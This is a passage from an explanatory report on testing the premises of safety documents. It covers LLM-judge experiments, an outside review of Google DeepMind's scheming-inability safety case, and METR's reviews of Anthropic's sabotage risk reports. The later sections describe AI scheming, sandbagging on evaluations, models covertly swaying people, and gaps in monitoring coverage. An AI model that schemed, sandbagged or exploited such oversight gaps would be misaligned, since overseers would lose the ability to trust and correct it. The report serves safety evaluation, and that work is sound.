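Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of the source material by having three judges do the same task twice with the same instructions, once with the material and once without it. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the bad items that a judge flags and the good items that it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything gets 100% on the bad items and 0% on the good ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Without the documents, Gemini flagged about 58% of the unsupported claims and left 57% of the supported ones alone:

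(58 + 57) / 2 = 57.5%

With the documents, both shares rose:

(74 + 85) / 2 = 79.5%

All three judges were far more accurate with the documents. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 with them and between 0.565 and 0.587 without them.

On RAGTruth, Opus had an F1 score of 0.217 (1 is perfect) without the source passages, while the much cheaper Gemini scored 0.336 with them. Opus scored 0.476 when it also had the passages, so paying for a better judge did help once the judge could see them. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it first on giving the reviewer the evidence.

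The researchers also tried to improve a judge that had no source by adding a program to detect contradictions within the answer. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per sound answer, but the share of errors the judge found also fell, from 65% to 30%. The faulty answers were internally consistent but contradicted their sources, so the program cleared many of them. A reviewer of safety documents that relied on consistency would probably produce similar results.

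Outside material can help by reducing false alarms, even when it doesn't expose more errors. When the judge checked news summaries without the original articles, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged slightly fewer of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. A reviewer of the clinic's specification might likewise raise fewer needless objections if it had the clinic's records, because it could find the answers to many of its questions there.

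In some tasks, the source made the judge less accurate. When the judge looked for errors in translations from English into German and Russian, the share it found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower with the English original than without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original led the judge to focus more on meaning and less on other mistakes. Across 49 types of error, the source helped most when the evidence was entirely outside the text and tended to do harm when the evidence was entirely within it. A developer might therefore run one review of the text alone and another with the records.

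### Revising a text on a judge's advice

Some developers have a model revise its text in response to a judge's objections without anyone checking the objections first. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to requests with constraints such as length, format and keywords. A program can check these constraints, so the researchers didn't need another judge to score the revisions. The table gives the results after one revision.

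| Feedback to the writing model | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the request | 88% |
| A program's exact list of unmet constraints | 90% |

The judge in the second row had not seen the task at all, although the writing model still had it. After that judge's feedback, the writing model fixed 90 of the 1,664 constraints and broke 331 that it had previously met:

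(90 − 331) / 1,664 = −14.5%

When the writing model received only the instruction to revise, it fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. The uninformed feedback did not help it find faults, and with that feedback it broke 331 constraints, about six times as many. In 185 of those cases, the judge had objected to something that was already right. The judge had not mentioned the other 146 constraints, which the writing model broke while changing something else.

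In a smaller test with 300 responses, each round of uninformed feedback lowered the share of constraints met, from 85% before feedback to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge. In a more realistic version, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the constraints, as if the developer had put them in separate instructions. The judge's feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points.

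Despite the 87%, revising without feedback was not safe on other tasks. In arithmetic, telling the model to revise cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the problem cut it only to 85%. The researchers think that a model can reread a request to check its constraints but has nothing new to compare a finished calculation with, so it changes correct answers. Seeing the problem didn't make a judge's feedback reliable either. Gemini's feedback still lowered the share of correct solutions slightly, to 86%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's raised it by almost six points.

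Automatic revision could damage a safety document in the same way. If the clinic's specification correctly gave 90 minutes for a night-time answer, a reviewer with no log might flag it as a possible typing error, and the writing model might change the figure to 9.

### Limits of the evidence

All three authors work at a company, Hosho, and the experiments need independent replication. The researchers wrote down 37 predictions before the runs meant to test them, which should make it harder to present a lucky result as an expected one. But they stored the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify when they wrote them. The researchers tested 81 of the predictions' 83 parts. Only 32 met the thresholds set in advance, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed. Kumar and colleagues list every failure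 and say that the theory should not get credit for the findings.

Some results also depend on a small language model that decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error people had marked. In one comparison using this model, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. A stricter method based on quoted words gave 95% and 92%, so the source's benefit disappeared. The main results on the 1,100 claims, the F1 scores and the constraints don't depend on this matching, but the experiment with the contradiction detector does.

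The judges checked answers to questions, summaries, translations and short calculations rather than safety documents, and the researchers already had the right source for each task. Many of the errors were, by definition, conflicts with that source, so judges naturally needed the source to find them. The more informative results are that a better judge made up little of the difference and that uninformed advice did a lot of damage. The percentages are unlikely to be the same for a 500-page safety case.

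### Right and wrong answer keys

An answer key can also supply outside facts. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ask how a student who can't answer an exam question could mark other students' answers without an answer key. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly difficult ones about business and finance. People with finance degrees marked the responses, and then five of the models judged them.

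Each judge worked with no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one a human expert had written. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human markers when choosing the correct one of two responses. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own | Expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
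| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Giving it its own reference answers widened this gap, because they contained its mistakes. An average over all the questions would hide the problem, since GPT-4o could answer about two thirds of the business questions. A safety reviewer's average might look good for the same reason, if most premises in the test documents concern things the model already knows.

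A good answer key also mattered more than a more capable judge. With high-quality references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human markers better than GPT-4o did with model-written references. These models are now old, but the result fits the later comparison between Opus and Gemini. The human markers also had the experts' answers, so some of the agreement may come from people and judges following the same key, although the researchers had checked each of their new answers at least twice.

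An incorrect reference answer can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a widely used test and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0, and concluded that the points did not form a triangle. A judge that trusted this reference answer would have marked the correct answer wrong.

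When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges often rejected correct responses. In some cases, a slightly wrong reference did more harm than one from an unrelated question, presumably because the judges relied on it more. Occasionally a judge detected that the reference was wrong and disregarded it, but a developer couldn't rely on this.

Reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people checked and found correct worked about as well as those written by experts. This suggests that a model could help assemble the evidence for a safety review if someone then verifies it, though the verification still takes time.

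### Judges that overruled the reference

Judges can make the opposite mistake and reject outside material because it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the correct reference answer with a different one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or to someone who had never played football. Judges had to mark an answer as correct if it matched the reference, so they only had to compare two names and needed no knowledge of football.

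The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. These are some of the results for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement came at random from the answers to other questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
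| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference exactly. In Lee and colleagues' own results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any of the four sets, which doesn't support their claim that every judge lost a substantial amount. The problem may therefore be much smaller in recent models that reason before they answer.

Asking an older judge to reason doesn't reliably reduce its loss. When GPT-4o was told to think step by step, its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with the random replacements, apparently because its reasoning led it back to the answer it already knew. With believable replacements, the same request reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss with random replacements to 34.1 points, which is still large.

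Several results suggest that prior knowledge causes the loss. The loss almost vanished when the replacement was the wrong answer the judge itself would have given. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for those that change quickly.

We would want a safety reviewer to object to an absurd record, but it should also report the conflict openly. A judge that rejects a false reference and returns only "incorrect" gives no sign that it has put the reference aside.

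A model would probably accept the clinic's log more readily than these references. Response times change and nobody has published this clinic's figures, so a model has little basis for replacing the logged times with its own estimate. A harder case would be a test record showing that a common sensor fails in conditions where, according to every textbook, it works. That record might be the most important evidence in the review, but a model's broad training would make it more likely to dismiss the record.

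Believable replacements usually caused smaller losses than random ones, which means the judges followed them more often. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, a slightly wrong reference could also mislead a judge more than an unrelated one. A reviewer could therefore wrongly accept or reject a source because of how plausible it sounds.

### Relevant, correct and actually used

These experiments suggest that outside material has to meet several conditions. One is that it must be relevant to the specific question, not just on the same subject. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge passages for a different question, about as long as the right ones. The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per sound answer with no passages, 20.9 with the wrong passages and 7.5 with the right ones. It apparently treated the lack of support in the wrong passages as a sign of error. The clinic could cause the same problem by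 supplying response times from another hospital.

Even correct material about the right case may be unsuitable as evidence. The judge checking news summaries had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it was given the original article. This fell to 0.618 when it was also given a good human-written summary, because it objected to true sentences that weren't in that summary. But on questions with only one right answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. There are many acceptable ways to write a safety case, so a developer who gives the reviewer an approved one as a model may get back a list of harmless differences.

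Having the right passage matters more than the amount of material. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Given just the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, the judge found nearly as many errors as with the full source, although false alarms rose a little. For the clinic's specification, a page of night-time answers would be more useful than the whole staff handbook.

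The outside material must also be correct, as the faulty answer keys showed, and developers shouldn't assume that it is. An incident database, for example, may omit incidents that nobody reported. A reviewer that treats the database as complete may reject a true statement about a fault missing from it.

Finally, the reviewer has to use the facts it receives. When the judge assessed summaries of long documents, giving it the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make use of so much text. Asking it to restate the source before judging lowered the score to 0.665. On a different set of answers, numbering the sentences in the source and requiring a citation for every objection reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, and the judge missed hardly any more errors. Citations also let a person see which records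 the reviewer relied on. It would make sense to require them when the reviewer accepts a premise too, because if it accepts a false one, there is no objection to check.

### Searches that return the same false premise

Outside material must also be independent of the people who wrote the document, because material that only repeats their claims adds no evidence. This is hard to ensure when the reviewer finds the material by searching. In a common search method called retrieval, a program divides a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the reviewer's query the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's.

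Suppose the reviewer wants to check the 10-minute figure and searches the clinic's files for "a nurse answers an emergency message within 10 minutes". The best match might be a line in the staffing plan: "We assume that a nurse answers an emergency message within 10 minutes." The hazard table, the test plan and an old draft of the specification would also match well. The evidence that the figure is wrong might look like this:

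03:07 received, 04:37 answered

This line records a 90-minute wait, but the only important word it shares with the query is a form of "answer", so the program may rank it below dozens of passages that repeat the premise. The reviewer would then report that several documents support the figure, and the clinic would trust the figure more than if the reviewer had never searched.

Searching the web may not solve the problem. If the clinic promises an answer within 10 minutes on its website and a local newspaper repeats the promise, the reviewer will find two more sources, but both will have taken the claim from the clinic. A document's writers can also copy from an outside source, as when Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from the regulator's guidance.

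Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives a false statement as background knowledge, although they did not test a search of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with false material than with none. It answered 44.6% of the questions correctly with no background material, 94.8% with the true material and 32.8% when the material was a plausible false answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, did not do worse with the false answer, scoring 35.8% compared with 31.6% with no material. Both models were answering questions, not reviewing documents, so the figures don't show how often a reviewer would accept a repeated premise.

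The wording of the search can affect which document it returns. A query for "times at which nurses answered messages at night" has a better chance of finding the log because it doesn't contain the 10-minute figure. If the log isn't in the collection, though, even that query may return the staffing plan.

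## How can a review test the premises themselves?

To test a premise, a reviewer has to work out what would be different in the world if it were false, and then check. For the clinic's 10 minutes, that means looking at night-time answers. For a premise about an unreleased AI model, it may be much harder to know where to look.

### A procedure in six steps

1. List the premises, including unstated ones. For each claim, the reviewer asks what must be true for the claim to follow. The clinic's specification states that a nurse answers within 10 minutes, and assumes without saying so that nights are like days.
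2. Rank the premises by how much depends on each. The reviewer supposes that a premise is false and counts the claims that lose their support. If the 10 minutes is wrong, the clinic loses its 15-minute promise, its hazard rating, its staffing plan and its test plan. If the 1 minute for routing is wrong, it loses only the promise and the hazard rating.
3. Name evidence that the author doesn't control. A log that the message system writes automatically is better than a figure from the project lead. The reviewer should choose the evidence before seeing what the developer offers.
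4. Search for counterexamples. One message that arrived at 03:07 and got its answer at 04:37 is enough to refute "a nurse always answers within 10 minutes".
5. Argue the opposite case. The reviewer writes the best argument that patients will wait too long, with evidence for each step. This takes more work than a list of objections, but it shows which objections matter.
6. Watch the premise once the system is in use, because it may be true at launch and false a year later.

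A language model can help with every step, but it can finish few of them from the text alone.

| Step | What a language model can do | What needs measurement or access |
|---|---|---|
| List | Find stated premises and suggest unstated ones | Learning about local habits that nobody wrote down |
| Rank | Trace which passages rely on each premise | Finding out what else in the real system relies on it |
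| Name evidence | Propose a record or a test | Obtaining the record or running the test |
| Counterexamples | Search published incidents | Searching private records and trying the system |
| Opposite case | Draft the argument | Checking the facts in it |
| Watch | Read logs and raise alarms | Recording the right events and acting on the alarms |

A model with permission to query the clinic's log could do some of the work in the last column, but only if someone had recorded the times.

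### Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026 a team from outside Google DeepMind published a review that used most of these steps. Its subject was a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company had published in 2025 about the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two main premises:

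- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what one is and where one is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If H stands for severe harm, T for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

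H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid. Google DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. But if the first premise is false, a model that fails all sixteen tests could still cause severe harm, so a reviewer should rank the first premise near the top.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the safety case's merits in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The safety case claims that the model is unable to scheme, which is easier to prove than that the model's goals are good. It sets out its argument clearly, and Google DeepMind released the tests for others to use. It also lists many of its own weaknesses. Google DeepMind had already raised ten of the reviewers' 20 defeaters.

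Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was only research but useful for anyone who wants to use such an argument to justify a release.

### What the review cost

Six people each gave the review about a day a week for three months:

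6 × 1/5 × 3 = 3.6 person-months

They estimate it at about four. One of them was Umair Siddique, who described the competence shadow. For some of the others, this was their first work on safety cases.

Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents, without a hazard log or a description of the tools, permissions and human checks around the model. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They drew their own diagram of the system, with 11 components, and concluded that the tests had examined only one of them, the language model.

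The paper also didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers chose a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

### Accidents as counterexamples

Google DeepMind justified requiring "top human-level" stealth by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the skill of the best humans to do either. The diagram of the safety case contains a stronger claim, that humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

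Barrett and colleagues looked for people who had caused large-scale harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, because people already had access to systems that could do great damage and the ordinary checks failed.

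CrowdStrike's outage meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss doesn't, because it was less than half that amount.

Both were accidents, though, and the safety case is about deliberate harm. The CrowdStrike outage still refutes the claim in the diagram as written, because the claim doesn't mention intent. But a defender could easily revise it so that no accident contradicts it, for example to "Humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm on purpose unless they are exceptionally stealthy."

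The outage does make the repaired premise less plausible. A saboteur who submitted the same update would have caused the same outage and could have called it a mistake. But the saboteur would have needed to know that the checks would miss it. The accidents we hear about are the few harmful changes that got through, out of an enormous number that people make. A saboteur can't count on being so lucky, and repeated attempts may attract attention. The outage shows that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, but it doesn't show how easily a saboteur could find such a gap.

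The review's appendix mentions a better counterexample, Société Générale, but gives no details. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on unauthorised bets that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had hidden behind fictitious trades. He deceived his overseers on purpose, although he presumably hoped to make money. It is hard to say whether his stealth was "top human-level" without a definition of the term.

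The company could test the repaired premise by having trusted engineers try to get harmless stand-ins for sabotage past ordinary code review and counting how many get through. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends that Anthropic run this kind of mock attack on several of its review processes, including code review. The result for human engineers might not carry over to an AI, but it would be better evidence about oversight than an analogy or an accident.

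Barrett and colleagues conclude that the stealth premise is "not established", which seems right. This is weaker than concluding that the premise is false.

### Following the citations

The reviewers also checked whether the sources cited in the safety case supported its claims. The case calls the need for basic situational awareness "expert consensus" and cites two works for it. A report by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't specify how much. The other work, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways AI can go wrong without situational awareness, and the safety case leaves these out. Three further papers mostly measure awareness and don't specify what level would be dangerous.

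The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about humans under oversight. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph containing the analogy with employees.

This kind of check suits a language model because it can read the cited papers in minutes, and a person can quickly verify any mismatch it reports. Even a text-only reviewer could have noticed that the promised examples were missing. But a source that supports a claim may itself be wrong, as the Boeing case showed, so the source still has to be checked after the citation passes.

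The reviewers then asked how much separate evidence the tests provided. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model couldn't reliably do these particular tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

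### Three counter-cases

The fifth step was to argue the opposite. The team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion, not that the model will cause harm.

The first objection is to the tests. A model might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging, and the safety case doesn't rule this out. The safety case also makes a claim about what the model could do, based on tests that record what it did.

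The second challenges the reliance on human oversight. The safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. An AI can produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model may share a fault. People also tire and come to trust a system that usually works. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

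According to the third, testing the product isn't enough. Results for one version may not apply to the next unless the company controls changes carefully, and no test of a model shows that the company will maintain its oversight under commercial pressure.

The first counter-case partly relies on a very demanding standard. The reviewers say that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing behaviour alone. That may be true, but it would count equally against every AI safety case that rests on such tests, so it doesn't help distinguish better cases from worse ones. The second counter-case is more useful because answering it requires facts that the company could supply, such as how much of the model's output people read.

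### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with much more access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic answered the checklist, and its staff answered further questions in writing and in interviews. METR also asked Anthropic to identify in the report which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. This is the ranking step, which the developer is well placed to do.

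In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved its concerns. In another, Anthropic said that an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

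METR also found a missing premise. The argument that Claude would not sabotage research at other AI companies is much weaker if one of them uses Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 report listed as one of its premises that no other AI company was using Claude this way, but the new report left this out. A language model could find such an omission by comparing the two reports, but only Anthropic or its customers could say whether the premise was still true.

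The review of automated research and development examined the evidence more closely. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it assumed dangerous automation would show up there first. METR thought this premise was probably correct but wanted an argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate fields such as biological weapons itself.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research was a survey of 16 staff on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so people who put the chance at 1% or 45% would have ticked the same box. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

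Five of the 16 participants originally chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four changed to the lowest answer, while the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have anchored people, since one table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". A reviewer who saw only the survey's result could not have discovered most of this.

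METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. The conclusion may well be true even though the report's evidence was inadequate, as with the unsound argument about Florence's age. But treating the lack of reports as evidence also assumes that someone who automated such research would be noticed and that the news would get out.

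Access comes with restrictions. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though METR wants to remove that veto in future. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. Barrett and colleagues were freer but had to guess at the system they were reviewing. Someone also has to request a review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of its August report but had not done so.

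### Questions from outside the document

A reviewer can avoid some of a document's blind spots by using a list of questions that the document's writers didn't choose. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects published defeaters and sorts them into seven broad categories. Many of its examples begin with "unless". For instance, a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

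Three of the categories show how this works on the clinic's premise that a nurse answers within 10 minutes:

- Logical fallacies include generalising from too little evidence. The premise may be false unless the clinic timed more than a few daytime messages.
- Contextual defeaters concern the conditions of use, such as human error, wrong settings and failed monitoring. A nurse answers in time unless someone has muted the alert.
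- Evidence validity defeaters concern the data and tests. The test supports the premise unless it left out the night shift.

The specification doesn't mention muted alerts, so a reviewer who worked only through its hazard table might never think of them. The categories came from other systems, so they prompt the reviewer to ask about muted alerts. A language model can do the tedious work of applying every category to every premise, but people will have to sort through the results, many of which will be trivial.

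The taxonomy is based on six safety arguments from ten papers. Gohar and colleagues warn that it may reinforce known patterns and miss new risks. A reviewer should therefore think freely about the system before using the categories.

Once someone has raised a defeater, it can easily get lost. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record based on a survey of 46 papers, from which they derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Each card covers what, when, who, why, where and how. One for the clinic might look like this:

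| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Night-time answers may take longer than 10 minutes |
| When | A reviewer raised this before launch, on version 2 of the specification |
| Who | A language model suggested it and the night manager investigated |
| Why | The allowances use up all 15 minutes, so any delay breaks the promise |
| Where | The night shift, after the message leaves the queue |
| How | Check the log for every shift, and reopen the question if staffing changes |

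The "how" field is particularly useful because it covers monitoring arrangements and the events that should trigger a new assessment. The "who" field shows later readers whether anyone who knew the night shift was involved. Cards also record objections that the developer rejected, so the next reviewer can check the reasons.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and have not yet tested them with users. Like other safety documents, a card can also be consistent but wrong. If the night manager copies the answer time from the staffing plan, the "how" field will look complete, but the premise will remain untested.

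### Watching premises in use

A premise can become false after a good review. The clinic may lose two night nurses, or its patient numbers may double. Barrett and colleagues say that an AI safety case should define the events that trigger a reassessment, the data the developer will collect, and the conditions under which the case no longer applies. Google DeepMind's case covers immediate successors of the tested models within four months. The reviewers thought this boundary was too informal, especially since the company is trying to improve planning and other abilities that the model must lack for the argument to hold.

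The monitoring must be able to show when the premise is false. For instance, if Anthropic had sent a daily test message that its biological-weapons filters should block, it would probably have discovered on the first day that the filters weren't working on its contractor platforms.

As with the Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying, a clean record may not prove much. Suppose the clinic logs 100 night-time messages and none gets a late answer. If 3% of answers are late in the long run, the chance of such a record is

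0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%

So the clinic can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% are late, but not that late answers never happen. Coverage matters as well. METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If a model misbehaved in five sessions and the company checked a random tenth of all sessions, the chance of checking at least one of the five would be

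1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

When a failure would be a disaster, people should have a way to learn that the premise is false before the failure happens. The clinic could set an alarm to go off at 8 minutes, before the answer is late. For AI, METR suggests tracking behaviours that might precede sabotage and how their frequency changes.

### Planting false premises

A developer can test its own reviewer by planting carried-through errors. The test might go as follows:

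1. Take safety documents whose important premises someone has checked against records.
2. In each, replace one true premise with a false one, then change every calculation, table and test that depends on it.
3. Have another person look for leftover contradictions and remove them.
4. Mix in unaltered documents and give the reviewer its normal instructions.
5. Count a success when the reviewer questions the planted premise and asks for evidence that would settle it. Count its needless requests too.

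Suppose the reviewer succeeds with 12 of 20 planted premises. The estimate is 60%, but 20 is a small number. Wilson's formula, a standard method for calculating a range around a proportion, uses p for the observed share, n for the number of trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its catch rate is about 39% to 78%. If a second reviewer catches 15 of 20, its interval is 53% to 89%. The two intervals overlap so much that the developer couldn't be sure which reviewer was better. With 120 caught out of 200, the first reviewer's interval narrows to 53% to 67%.

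The developer should also score different kinds of premise separately. A reviewer might catch nine of ten false premises about general facts but only three of ten about local ones. The total is again 12 of 20, but that 60% would be a poor guide to how well the reviewer handles either kind.

A catch rate also gives a rough idea of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer finds 60% of planted premises and also turns up 3 real false ones, the document may have had

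3 / 0.6 = 5

real ones, leaving two undiscovered. But this assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and they are probably harder. The people who plant errors can plant only the kinds they think of, while the real errors have already survived the writers' own checks. If the reviewer catches real ones at half the rate, there were about ten and seven remain. The planted score is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate. It is most useful for discovering that a reviewer is bad, or that a change to its instructions has made it worse.

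### Slow reviews and new risks

Testing premises is slow. The review of Google DeepMind's case took three months, and Google DeepMind claimed the case covered new models for only four months. METR took two weeks to produce a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report and more than seven weeks to finish its review on automated research. A company that releases a model every few months might reasonably say it can't wait that long.

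A shorter review may provide much of the benefit. Barrett's team noticed many of the problems it later developed when it first read the safety case, before any structured analysis. The team says that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Two members later weighed the test results using a formal theory of evidence, and found the exercise instructive but its output not directly useful. A developer in a hurry could have a language model list and rank the premises in a day, then have people review the top three. The review can also start before the document is finished, since some premises, such as those about human oversight, don't depend on the final test scores.

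Some tests can't be sped up. If a premise is about what happens after six months of use, someone has to wait six months or release the system without knowing whether the premise is true.

The lack of ground truth is a harder problem. Clinics have logs and aircraft have flight recorders, but no one has records of an AI causing a catastrophe by scheming, and it would be wrong to cause one to get the data. Reviewers can still break a premise into parts and test some of them. For example, a company can test part of the premise "our staff would notice sabotage" by planting faults and measuring how often staff notice them. METR asked Anthropic for falsifiable claims about how complex a task a model would need to complete to carry out each kind of sabotage, so that someone could test whether the model can complete tasks that complex. In a review of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological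 risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests with outside groups and conduct independent risk assessments.

Testing won't settle every premise. A sufficiently stealthy model could hide its ability during a stealth test, so the test is least reliable for the most dangerous models. When a test is unreliable, the reviewer should ask the developer to label the premise as a judgement, say how much of the conclusion depends on it, and state what observation would change the developer's mind. The developer can then decide whether to limit the model's access until there is better evidence.
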